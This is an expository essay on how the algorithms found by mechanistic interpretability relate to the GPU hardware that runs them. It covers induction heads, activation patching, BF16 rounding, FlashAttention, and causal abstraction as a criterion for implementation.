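# Linking the algorithms neural networks learn to the hardware that runs them

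## What mechanistic interpretability explains and where its explanations stop

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Engineers write the program that trains a network, but the procedure the trained network follows emerges during training. That procedure is spread across millions or billions of numbers, and researchers have to recover it afterwards. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists features, circuits and learned algorithms as the internal mechanisms that researchers hope to find.

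Those are all mathematical objects. The network runs on a chip full of memory cells, arithmetic units and logic gates, which interpretability papers typically don't mention. The mathematical and physical descriptions should fit together, since they describe the same computation. It is less clear whether someone who wants to understand a model needs to care how they fit, and discussing that question requires some vocabulary.

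### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its *weights* are numbers set during training that determine how strongly one part of the network affects another, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they vary with the input.

Most current work concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is just a long list of numbers. Every layer then contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither replaces the vector. They add to it, and the running total is the *residual stream*. Barez,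 Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its state after layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where h₀ is the vector for the input tokens and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in each layer k. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step, which for a fixed input does little more than rescale the vector.) Because the total is a plain sum, a researcher can take it apart again and ask what each component contributed.

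An attention head computes three short vectors at every position, called the query, the key and the value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at each position it can attend to, divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It then uses those weights to average the values and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

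### A small learned algorithm

Together, such parts can perform induction, for example. If the current token has occurred earlier in the text, they predict whatever followed it last time. Suppose a text contains "Marta Vidal" near the start and "Marta" again some pages later. A model that follows this procedure will give "Vidal" a high probability as the next token, even if the name never appeared in its training data.

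Two attention heads in different layers are enough for a model to predict "Vidal" after a second "Marta" if "Marta Vidal" appeared earlier. At the position of "Vidal", the head in the earlier layer attends to the previous token and records in the residual stream that this token was "Marta". At the second "Marta", the head in the later layer produces a query that matches this record. Its attention score is high at "Vidal", so it copies that token's identity into the residual stream at the current position, which shifts the model's output towards "Vidal". The heads must be in this order because the later one can only match a record that the earlier one has already made.

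Barez and colleagues use this pair of heads as an example of a *circuit*: a part of the network's graph of computations in which the nodes are components or features and the edges carry information between them. (Chips contain circuits too. Those will always be "electronic circuits" here.)

The record "the preceding token was Marta" is a *feature*, a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually look for a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If φ is the direction and h the activation vector, the dot product φ·h measures how strongly the feature is present. Some neurons (single coordinates of an MLP's inner vector) correspond to one feature each, but many respond to several apparently unrelated things.

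The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons or, more generally, more features than its vectors have dimensions. For example, two dimensions can hold three features as unit-length arrows 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the dot products along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Many networks include an operation that sets negative numbers to zero, which removes this interference completely. If two features are active, their dot products are ½ each, which is weaker but still recognisable. If all three are active, the arrows cancel and all three dot products are zero. Superposition therefore works as long as few features are active at once, which is plausible for language, where most topics are absent from most sentences.

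Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several meanings can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, and that the standard methods for extracting features can return interpretable ones where no superposition exists. Also, not every feature has to be a linear direction.

### Testing the story by patching

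The account of induction above describes the network's arithmetic, but plausible accounts like it are easy to invent. Researchers test them with an *intervention*, in which they set part of the network to a chosen value and see what changes downstream. The most common kind is activation patching. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes it as replacing the activations at a specific place in the network to test what that place does.

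To test the explanation of induction, one could run the model on "Marta Vidal arrived. Marta" and on "Jonas Vidal arrived. Marta", saving the activations from the second run. One could then repeat the first run, replacing the earlier head's output at "Vidal" with its saved output, which records "Jonas" as the preceding token. If the explanation is right, the later head no longer finds its match and the probability of "Vidal" drops, although the input text has not changed. The same swap at "arrived" should have very little effect.

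A successful patch shows that a component matters, but not that the researcher has found the whole mechanism. Barez and colleagues list this incompleteness first among the field's limitations, because other pathways may contribute to the same behaviour. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) criticises many studies for locating a component without explaining what it does. It cites work on factual recall, in which researchers located facts in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but editing those layers did not change the facts in the way the location suggested.

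All of this happens in software. The researcher overwrites a named array in the model's code and doesn't need to know which memory cells hold it during that run.

### The comparison with a compiled program

The best-known description of mechanistic interpretability compares it to reverse-engineering a compiled program. Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, made the comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from June 2022. Most software ships as a compiled program, or binary, which is a long sequence of machine instructions without the variable names and comments that made the original code readable. To understand what the program does, a reader has to divide the computer's memory into variables and then work out what each one represents.

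| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Weights |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state, memory | Activations |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

Olah takes the comparison between neural networks and computer programs seriously mainly because it suggests a way to understand a network without testing every possible input. Such testing is infeasible because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their dimension. Engineers can't test every input to an operating system either, but they can understand it because its code is a finite description of all its behaviour, as a network's weights are. Researchers can hope to read the weights, provided the activations break up into parts that make sense on their own, as a program's memory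 breaks up into variables.

In the table, the network architecture corresponds to the processor. Olah describes the weights as running on "exotic virtual machines", and a virtual machine is software that behaves like a processor. The architecture is such software, a few hundred or few thousand lines of code stating which arrays to multiply and add. It still needs a chip to run on, and the table has no row for the chip.

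The instructions a chip executes, however, come from *kernels*, small programs that each carry out an operation such as a matrix multiplication. The kernels load the weights as data. Olah mentions hardware once in the note, remarking that processors operate on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to keep related information together. Olah compares this to the way a network's activation function encourages features to line up with neurons, but the activation function is itself software.

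None of this is a mistake on Olah's part, since people who reverse-engineer ordinary software rarely examine the processor either. They rely on the manufacturer's manual, which defines what every instruction does. The equations for a transformer layer play a similar role but are less complete, because they describe operations on exact real numbers and do not specify how a chip with a limited number of bits should round them.

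### Marr's levels, and a disagreement about where the field sits

Cognitive scientists have an older scheme for sorting such explanations. In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr argued that we must understand any information-processing machine at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The top level is what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect from a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not affect the total, neither does paying for them in two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr notes that these conditions together define addition. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm. The register might use Arabic numerals and add from the rightmost digits, carrying when a sum exceeds nine. With Roman numerals it would need another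 method. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors, and Marr mentions a tic-tac-toe machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

It seems easy enough to apply this to a language model. Yet authors who have tried it disagree about where mechanistic interpretability belongs.

Several researchers place mechanistic interpretability at the implementation level, the lowest level of explanation. Ku and colleagues list induction heads and activation patching there, alongside recordings from single neurons in the brain, and use "physical substrate" to refer to a language model's artificial neurons. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, likewise think interpretability is at its best on this level, where it reveals how patterns of weights and activations realise a function.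 Their main example is a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Researchers found that it adds numbers by turning them into rotations around a circle. That is surely the discovery of an algorithm, and Holtzman and Tan accept that interpretability can contribute on the algorithmic level too.

In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) judge that most interpretability research so far has dealt with implementation questions. They ask which "physical circuits" (layers, units and attention heads) in a model produce deception. They also repeat the cash register example, in which the bottom level is mechanical parts or silicon. The paper therefore places the physical level of a cash register in its hardware but that of a language model in components of the network, although the language model also runs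 on silicon.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) places mechanistic interpretability one level above implementation, at the level of representations and algorithms. Some researchers in the field study what a network represents, and others study which operations it performs on those representations. The paper also broadens the implementation level to include a "physical or software medium", so code can count as an implementation. Vilas and colleagues do this more explicitly. They define a transformer's implementation level as its attention and MLP modules, which they call a "virtual substrate", and add a level above it for primitive operations such as looking up a stored value by its key.

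Much of this is a disagreement about words. In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that Marr's levels are kinds of analysis, not layers of objects ordered by size. On that reading, the level an object belongs to depends on the question. An attention head belongs to the implementation if the question is how a network manages induction, and to the algorithm if the question is what a chip is computing. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between the two levels.

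Still, calling attention heads physical suggests that the physical account is complete once the heads are found, which leaves no place for asking whether the chip carries out the computation described in terms of heads. Marr's earlier scheme would have avoided this problem. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) distinguished four levels, separating the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm from the hardware in which those mechanisms exist. An attention head fits naturally at the level of mechanisms, and only the chip belongs at the hardware level.

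From here on, the *network level* means the description in terms of weights, activations and the operations between them, as they appear in the model's code. The *hardware level* means the description in terms of stored bits, arithmetic units, logic gates and voltages.

### Does the hardware matter?

With those terms, there are two links to examine. The first, between a learned algorithm and the network level, concerns whether this network really performs induction and whether these two heads carry it out. Interpretability researchers test this link constantly, and patching is one way to do so. The second link is between the network level and the hardware level. Here researchers mostly assume, without testing, that the chip really carries out the operations in the code.

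*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) draws on the philosophy of computation to make a reasonable case for leaving hardware out of explanations of neural networks. A computation is defined by how its parts are organised and which states they can distinguish, so mechanical, electronic and magnetic devices can all perform the same one. Deep networks operate on digits, and the computation is the same whether or not a chip represents those digits as voltage ranges. Explanations also have to stop somewhere, and in practice they stop at parts that a discipline finds unproblematic, which is why biologists do not usually continue down to particle physics.

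A lower-level explanation can even obscure general facts. Bechtel and Shagrir give the example of two components that inhibit each other. Over a wide range of conditions, they act as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal becomes much weaker. This is true whatever the components are made of, but a description of every molecule would make it hard to see. Similarly, the two heads that perform induction are preserved when a model's weights are copied to a different make of chip, so an explanation that mentioned transistors would be longer and less general.

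But Rabiza's argument holds only if the physical device has enough distinct states and does not miscompute. Analysis at the network level cannot confirm this, because it is a claim about actual chips. Rabiza also says that an analysis of the abstract model typically misses the effects of software and hardware interacting as the program runs, and the consequences of compiling the code into machine instructions. Knowing about those requires what the philosopher Kathleen Creel calls run transparency, an understanding of how a program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

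Marr held that the levels of explanation are only loosely coupled, so one can study an algorithm without studying transistors. He also concluded from this that some phenomena, such as the afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb, are explained mainly at the physical level. The equivalent for a language model would be an answer that changes when the same weights and prompt are run on a different machine. No feature or attention head could account for the difference on its own, since the weights are identical on both machines.

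Marr also thought that hardware influences which algorithm a system uses. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, and this favours parallel methods that would suit a conventional computer badly. Neural networks learn their algorithms on chips with limited precision. If that precision affects training, it also affects the weights, and a researcher could correctly describe the resulting algorithm at the network level without finding out why the network learned that one.

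## How a network's arithmetic is carried out on a chip

Nearly all of a transformer's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. For example, a layer computes its query vectors by multiplying the residual stream at every position by a weight matrix. In the model's code, this is one short line, such as `q = h @ W`, where `@` is Python's symbol for matrix multiplication. The hardware level consists of the steps the chip takes to carry out that line.

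Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, sizes typical of a model with several billion weights. Each of the 4,096 outputs is a dot product of two vectors of 4,096 numbers, so one token needs about 16.8 million multiplications and almost as many additions for this line alone.

### From a line of code to tiles of numbers

Python passes both arrays to a library, usually PyTorch, to do this arithmetic. The library selects a kernel suited to the chip, the number format and the size of the arrays. Engineers wrote most of these kernels in advance, and a compiler translated them into the chip's machine instructions. Compilers can also build new kernels by merging several simple operations.

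The chip is usually a GPU (graphics processing unit), which has many arithmetic units working in parallel. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes the memory of one widely used GPU, NVIDIA's A100. Its 40 to 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory sit next to the processor, hold the weights and activations, and can transfer 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. The processor has 108 multiprocessors, each with 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory. This on-chip memory is about ten times as fast as the high-bandwidth memory but totals only about 20 megabytes.

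At two bytes per weight, W takes up about 34 megabytes, so it doesn't fit. The kernel therefore works on tiles, which are small rectangular pieces of the matrices. One multiprocessor might compute 128 of the outputs for 128 tokens. It loads the first 64 coordinates of those tokens' vectors and the matching piece of W (16 kilobytes each), multiplies the two pieces and keeps the results as running totals. Then it loads the next 64 coordinates and adds their products to the totals. After 64 rounds it has covered all 4,096 coordinates, and it writes the finished outputs to the large memory. (The size of the tiles affects the order in which the chip adds the products, which matters slightly because of rounding.)

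The transfers can take much longer than the arithmetic. With a single token, the kernel has to read all 34 megabytes of W, which takes at least 17 microseconds, and uses each weight once. The arithmetic needs only about a tenth of a microsecond, because an A100 can do roughly 110,000 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick, at 1.4 billion ticks per second. With thousands of tokens, the kernel can use each tile of W many times, and the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Dao and colleagues call an operation memory-bound if transfers determine its speed and compute-bound if arithmetic does. Apart from large matrix multiplications, most operations in a transformer are memory-bound.

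The usual remedy is kernel fusion, in which one kernel carries out several consecutive operations. The intermediate results stay in on-chip memory and are discarded after use. An activation named in the model's code may therefore never reach the large memory, where a researcher's software could read it.

### From a product to transistors

How an arithmetic unit multiplies two numbers depends on how the chip stores them. The most common format in large models is BF16, which, as Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, explain, has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. Apart from zero and a few special cases, the bits represent the number

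$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{128}\right)$$

where s is the sign bit, e is the exponent bits read as a whole number and f is the fraction bits read as a whole number from 0 to 127. The number 3 equals 2 × 1.5, so its exponent is 128, its fraction is 64 and its sixteen bits are 0 10000000 1000000. The 1 in the brackets takes up no storage because it is always there, which is why seven fraction bits give eight bits of precision.

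To multiply two such numbers, the unit adds their exponents, works out the sign and multiplies the two bracketed factors by long multiplication. This is easy in binary because the product of two digits is 1 only if both digits are 1, so an AND gate can compute it. Two 8-digit factors need 64 AND gates, and further gates add up the resulting rows and pass on the carries. For example, 1.5 × 1.25 is 1.1 × 1.01 in binary, and the gates produce 1.111, which is 1.875.

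Each gate consists of a few transistors, which are switches controlled by a voltage. In the most common design, a NAND gate (an AND gate with its output inverted) has four. Two, in series, connect the output to ground when both inputs are high. The other two, in parallel, connect it to the supply voltage when either input is low. Adding an inverter, made of two more transistors, turns the NAND gate into an AND gate.

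Two 8-bit factors can have a 16-bit product, so at some point the chip has to round. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, so rounding to the nearest one changes a result by at most half that, or 1/256. Between 2 and 4, both the gaps and the numbers are twice as large, and this scaling continues at each power of two, so the largest relative rounding error is 1 part in 256 throughout the format's normal range.

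Addition has the same limit. Qiu and Yao describe how the unit aligns the exponents, adds the fractions, shifts the sum back into standard form and rounds it, usually to the nearest number and, in a tie, to the one whose last bit is 0. In BF16, 256 + 1 gives 256, because 257 is halfway between 256 and 258, the nearest numbers the format can represent, and the tie goes to 256.

| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Largest relative rounding error | Largest number |
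|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 1 in 16,777,216 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 1 in 2,048 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 1 in 256 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 1, 4, 3 | 1 in 16 | 448 |

Developers prefer BF16 to FP16 because it covers a wider range of values, even though FP16 is the same size and eight times as precise. During training, many of the numbers that determine how to adjust the weights are tiny, and FP16 tends to round them to zero. BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32, so it covers the same range. Developers also limit rounding error by mixing formats. They do most of the computation in 16 bits but keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, and the matrix units of a GPU typically keep their running totals in FP32 too. Some developers use even lower precision for the MLP layers, running them in FP8 while leaving attention in BF16.

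Errors of up to 1 in 256 are tolerable partly because they go in both directions and tend to cancel, but Qiu and Yao trace a collapse in training to errors that kept going in the same direction.

### Why the physics can be left out

Transistors handle voltages rather than ones and zeros. These voltages vary continuously and depend on temperature, age, interference from nearby wires and small differences in manufacturing. Hardly anyone who writes a kernel thinks about voltages, because chip designers have worked hard to make them safe to ignore.

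Chip designers protect bits from electrical interference by leaving a margin between the voltages that mean 0 and those that mean 1. Suppose a gate treats any input below 0.3 volts as 0 and any input above 0.5 volts as 1, but always outputs less than 0.1 volts or more than 0.7. Interference of up to 0.2 volts then can't change a bit. The next gate also produces a clean output from the slightly disturbed input, so small disturbances don't build up along a chain of thousands of gates the way they would in an analogue device.

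When the inputs of a multiplier change, its gates take a moment to settle, and its output passes through wrong values before then. Storage elements between the stages of a chip therefore copy their inputs only when a clock ticks, and designers make the interval between ticks longer than the slowest path needs to settle. One can then describe the chip's operation as a sequence of states, one per tick, without mentioning what happens in between.

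The instruction set is the layer above the gates. It defines what each machine instruction does to the chip's memory and registers (the small stores that feed its arithmetic units). Compilers rely on these definitions, and hardware engineers can change anything beneath the instruction set as long as the instructions keep their defined effects. Before a chip is manufactured, engineers run huge numbers of test programs on a simulation of the design, and for units such as multipliers they often prove mathematically that the design is correct. NVIDIA publishes a virtual instruction set called PTX, which its driver translates into the native instructions of each GPU.

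Developers can usually stop at such a boundary. The ANE Guide, which covers the Neural Engine accelerator in Apple's phones and computers, has a chapter break at this point, titled *Interlude. Below the API*. Readers who only want to send work to the chip can skip everything after it, including the compiler, driver, firmware, multiply-and-add hardware and memory system. The guide recommends the second half to people who need to explain a numerical result, predict how an unmeasured chip will behave or find out why a program won't compile.

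Engineers designed the link from model code to transistors. They chose in advance which voltages stand for 1 and which bits stand for the number 3, so they can check a chip against that specification and treat a mismatch as a defect. Nobody chose which direction in the residual stream stands for "the preceding token was Marta". An interpretability researcher has to discover that mapping, and a mistake in it is a false hypothesis about the network.

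The specifications leave some things open, such as the exact rounding of a result. PyTorch's documentation page *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention* defines its attention function with about two dozen lines of Python, but warns that the output may differ depending on which kernel runs, because fusing floating-point operations changes the rounding. Two kernels can therefore return different bits even though both follow the definition.

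### Where a feature is on the chip

In the induction example, an attention head writes "the preceding token was Marta" into the residual stream at the position of "Vidal". A nerve cell stays in one place in the brain, so someone used to thinking about brains might ask where on the chip this happens.

No part of the chip is reserved for the head. Its weights are stored in the large memory at addresses that the software assigned when it loaded the model, and these may change the next time the model is loaded. All heads and neurons use the same arithmetic units in turn. The chip can do about 110,000 multiply-and-add steps per tick, so the 16.8 million steps for W would occupy all the units for about 150 ticks, after which they would move on to the next matrix. A model with seven billion weights needs about seven billion steps per token, so each unit would do more than 60,000 of them, for neurons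 in every layer.

The residual stream at "Vidal" is easier to find, at least briefly. In BF16, its 4,096 numbers take up 8,192 bytes. One kernel writes them to the large memory, and later kernels read them. During those reads, several multiprocessors also hold copies of parts of the vector. After the last step that uses the vector, the software reuses the same memory cells for unrelated data.

Large models don't fit on one chip, so engineers may split an MLP's neurons evenly across eight chips. Each chip computes what its own neurons contribute to all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. These eight partial sums stay on separate chips until the chips exchange them and add them up to get the MLP's output.

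Finding the vector still doesn't locate the feature. Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, with h = (3, 1), and the "Marta" feature has the direction φ = (0.6, 0.8). The feature's strength is then φ·h = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The chip stores the 3 and the 1, but it doesn't store the 2.6 and normally never computes it.

The feature can affect the output anyway because matrix multiplication is linear. For any weight matrix W,

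$$Wh = (\varphi\cdot h)\,W\varphi + W\left(h - (\varphi\cdot h)\,\varphi\right)$$

The first term is the contribution of the "Marta" feature, and the second is the contribution of everything else. A researcher can split the result this way on paper, but the kernel multiplies W by h and produces only the total. The strength 2.6 appears in the model's own computation only if φ is one of the rows of W, for example because one neuron detects this feature and nothing else.

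The researcher's software therefore usually computes the strength in an extra kernel that the model itself doesn't need. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) presents a library with several such tools. One, the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream from a middle layer by the matrix that the model applies only after its last layer, to see which next token the model would predict at that stage. Another, steering, adds a chosen vector to a layer's output.

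Steering the example by φ should raise the feature's strength from 2.6 to 3.6 and change h to (3.6, 1.8). BF16 cannot represent 3.6 or 1.8 exactly, so the chip stores 3.59375 and 1.796875, and the strength becomes 3.59375. The error is negligible here. The researcher changes one quantity at the network level, but on the chip this may change every stored number for which φ has a nonzero coordinate, which in a real model could be all 4,096.

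The feature is still real, just as the average of a spreadsheet column is a fact about the column even if no cell contains it. But nobody could find the feature by watching a fixed set of memory cells or multipliers without first knowing where the software has put the vector and which direction represents the feature.

### Attention without a stored pattern

A feature's strength is missing from the chip because it was never part of the model's code. The *attention pattern* can also be missing, even though it is in the code. For each position in the text, this table of attention weights gives the share of attention that goes to each position it can attend to. Researchers rely on it to recognise induction heads, whose pattern has a high weight at "Vidal" when the current token is the second "Marta".

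With the queries, keys and values of one head stacked into matrices Q, K and V, attention is

$$S = \frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt d}, \qquad P = \text{softmax}(S), \qquad O = PV$$

where d is the dimension of the vectors, S contains the scores, P is the pattern and O is the head's output. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights by replacing every score s with eˢ and dividing by the row's sum. For a text of N tokens, S and P have N × N entries. A standard implementation writes both to the large memory and reads them back. For 100,000 tokens, P alone has ten billion entries, or 20 gigabytes in BF16, for a single head in a single layer.

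FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced, computes the same output without storing S or P. It loads the keys and values onto the chip in blocks, so it must start averaging values before it has computed all the scores. This is difficult because softmax divides by a sum over the whole row. Because e¹⁰⁰ is already too large for FP32, softmax implementations also subtract the row's largest score from every score before exponentiating, but that largest score may be in the last block.

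The solution is to keep provisional results and correct them. For each query, the kernel maintains the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials so far (ℓ) and a weighted sum of the values so far (o). When a new block arrives with scores sⱼ and values vⱼ, it computes

$$m' = \max(m, \max_j s_j), \qquad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}o + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}v_j$$

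The factor e^(m−m′) converts the old totals to the new maximum. After the last block, o divided by ℓ is the output. This technique is called online softmax. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) uses the version described here, which divides only after the last block, and Qiu and Yao describe the same version. The original *FlashAttention* (2022) divides after every block and produces the same result.

A small example has four earlier positions in two blocks of two. The scores are 0 and ln 2 in the first block, and ln 4 and 0 in the second. The values are the single numbers 8, 4, 6 and 0.

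| Stage | Largest score m | Normaliser ℓ | Weighted sum o |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first block | ln 2 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 8 + 1 × 4 = 8 |
| Old totals converted to the new maximum | ln 4 | 0.75 | 4 |
| After the second block | ln 4 | 0.75 + 1 + 0.25 = 2 | 4 + 1 × 6 + 0.25 × 0 = 10 |

The output is 10 / 2 = 5. Ordinary softmax gives the four positions weights of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, and the weighted average of the values is also 5.

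The third position ("Vidal") has an attention weight of 1/2. A researcher would look up this number in the attention pattern, but the kernel never computed it. The kernel computed a provisional weight of 1 for this position, used it and discarded it. The chip holds only unnormalised weights, one block at a time, and those in different blocks may be computed relative to different maxima, so it doesn't hold the pattern even in pieces. The exception is training, where the backward pass (the stage that works out how to adjust the network's weights) recomputes the pattern block by block from the queries, the keys and the saved normalisers.

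Dao and colleagues prove that the method returns exactly softmax(QKᵀ)V if there is no rounding error, and that its extra memory grows only in proportion to N. On an A100, with a GPT-2 model and 1,024 tokens, they measured 4.4 gigabytes of traffic to and from the large memory, compared with 40.3 for standard attention. The forward and backward passes took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7, even though the method did about 13% more arithmetic.

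The hardware also determines how the kernel divides the computation. Dao and colleagues calculate the block size by dividing the on-chip memory by four times the vectors' dimension. *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a 2026 survey, notes that on-chip memory differs between GPU generations, and that the later FlashAttention-3's FP8 speed-ups are unavailable on A100s or older GPUs. The same weights and model code can therefore produce different intermediate numbers on two chips, even though they define the same pattern mathematically.

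### Reading the pattern changes the kernel

Researchers often look at attention patterns, but according to current documentation, PyTorch's attention function doesn't return them. It automatically chooses among several kernels and returns only the attention output. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *Attention*, the company's library uses the FlashAttention-2 algorithm and can also return statistics for the backward pass, but not the pattern.

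Many researchers load open models through Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face. In the documentation for version 5.12, Hugging Face's *Attention backends* contrasts the optimised kernels with basic attention, called "eager", which stores the full matrix. In nnterp, access to attention patterns is off by default, and turning it on switches the model to eager attention, according to NDIF's *nnterp.standardized_transformer module*. Dumas notes that this is slower and that reading the patterns is incompatible with FlashAttention.

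TransformerLens, another popular interpretability library, loads models with eager attention in 32-bit precision by default, according to its contributor guide, *AGENTS.md*. If a model normally runs in BF16 with FlashAttention, a pattern from a default TransformerLens run therefore comes from a different kernel and number format than the model normally uses.

Older versions of TransformerLens also reimplemented every model and, by default, rearranged its weights in ways meant to leave the predictions unchanged. Version 3 instead wraps the original code and leaves the weights alone unless the user requests otherwise. The developers explain that any divergence between the reimplementation and the original had been a possible source of bugs.

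Measuring attention in an eager run instead of a FlashAttention run probably matters little for most purposes, because all these kernels compute the same function apart from rounding. If a head puts 90% of its attention on "Vidal" in the eager run, it is very unlikely to attend mostly to another token in the FlashAttention run. The measurement is less reliable when the effect is about as small as the rounding error, as it might be when two candidate tokens are almost tied. An eager run's attention pattern is also poor evidence about why a FlashAttention run produced its output if rerunning with the eager kernel doesn't reproduce that output.

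A researcher can read a pattern without disturbing the run by saving the queries and keys, letting FlashAttention proceed as usual, and computing the pattern afterwards. The result has its own rounding, but it describes the vectors that the run used. This doesn't help with interventions on the pattern itself, because a FlashAttention run has no stored pattern to overwrite. Patching a head's output, as in the induction example, works with either kind of kernel because both return that output.

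Bugs are a more serious problem than rounding. Hugging Face's *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* corrects the Transformers code for Llama and several model families that had copied it, including Gemma and OLMo. A mask tells the attention function which positions to ignore, such as padding or later tokens. The masking went wrong when a user requested the attention weights, so requesting them could change the computation the user was trying to measure. The correction included tests to check that the optimised and eager versions give matching outputs when users request the weights.

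Programmers can also be wrong about which kernel is running. In 2026, Hugging Face's *Fix silent SDPA math-kernel fallback for GQA* dealt with models such as Gemma 4, in which some attention heads were too large for the fast kernels under the settings that the Transformers library used. PyTorch switched to the unfused kernel without notice. That kernel stored the complete N × N table of scores, and the chip ran out of memory on long texts.

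Running the model with both kernels and comparing the outputs is a simple precaution, but a small discrepancy is hard to interpret. The TransformerLens guide forbids contributors to dismiss one as floating-point noise without evidence, because bugs and accumulated rounding "look identical at noise scale". Fixing the software and hardware setup removes some of the ambiguity. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that specifies the GPU type, driver and library versions for every request and uses custom kernels that always add numbers in the same order, so repeated runs should match bit for bit. If the output of such a system changes when a researcher switches on a measurement, the researcher at least knows that the measurement caused the change.

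## When a chip counts as implementing an algorithm

Suppose a chip runs a language model that outputs "Vidal" after the second "Marta". The output alone doesn't show that the chip implements induction, because a chip that looked up the answer in a stored list would output the same name. Matching internal states wouldn't show it either, because an engineer could record every bit of the run and play the recording back on a second chip, which would then hold the same bits at every tick. But if someone changed the same bit in both chips partway through, the original chip would use the changed bit in its later calculations, while the second would keep playing the recording.

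Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base their account of implementation on *causal abstraction*, which compares a detailed description of a system with a simpler one and requires corresponding interventions to have matching effects. The same definition applies whether the detailed description is a network and the simpler one an algorithm, or the detailed one is a chip and the simpler one a network.

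### Causal models and interventions

Both descriptions have to be causal models. A *causal model* consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables.

Geiger, Harding and Icard's example is a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces. The pairs match if the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Two circles match two smiling faces because both pairs are equal. A circle and a square match a smiling face and a frowning face because both pairs are unequal. A circle and a square do not match two smiling faces because only the faces are equal.

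A simple algorithm for this task has seven variables. A₁ and A₂ represent the shapes and A₃ and A₄ the faces, each coded as 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if the shapes are equal and 0 if they aren't, and B₂ does the same for the faces. C is 1 ("match") if B₁ equals B₂ and 0 ("no match") otherwise. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), B₁ is 0, B₂ is 1 and C is 0. For a model M, Run(M) denotes the values of all its variables after all its mechanisms have run.

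A *hard intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we set B₁ to 1 on this input, B₁ no longer depends on the shapes, B₂ stays 1, and C changes to 1. Activation patching is a hard intervention in which the constant is the value the variable has on another input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls this an interchange intervention.

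### When interventions match

Let L be the detailed, low-level model and H the simpler, high-level one. Comparing them takes two maps. The first, τ, translates the values of L's variables into values of H's variables. The second, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an *exact transformation* of L if

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention i in a chosen set, where Lᵢ is the model L after the intervention. On the left, we intervene on the low-level model, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the high-level model. If the two sides always agree, someone who knows only H can predict the effects of interventions on L, at least as far as H's variables go.

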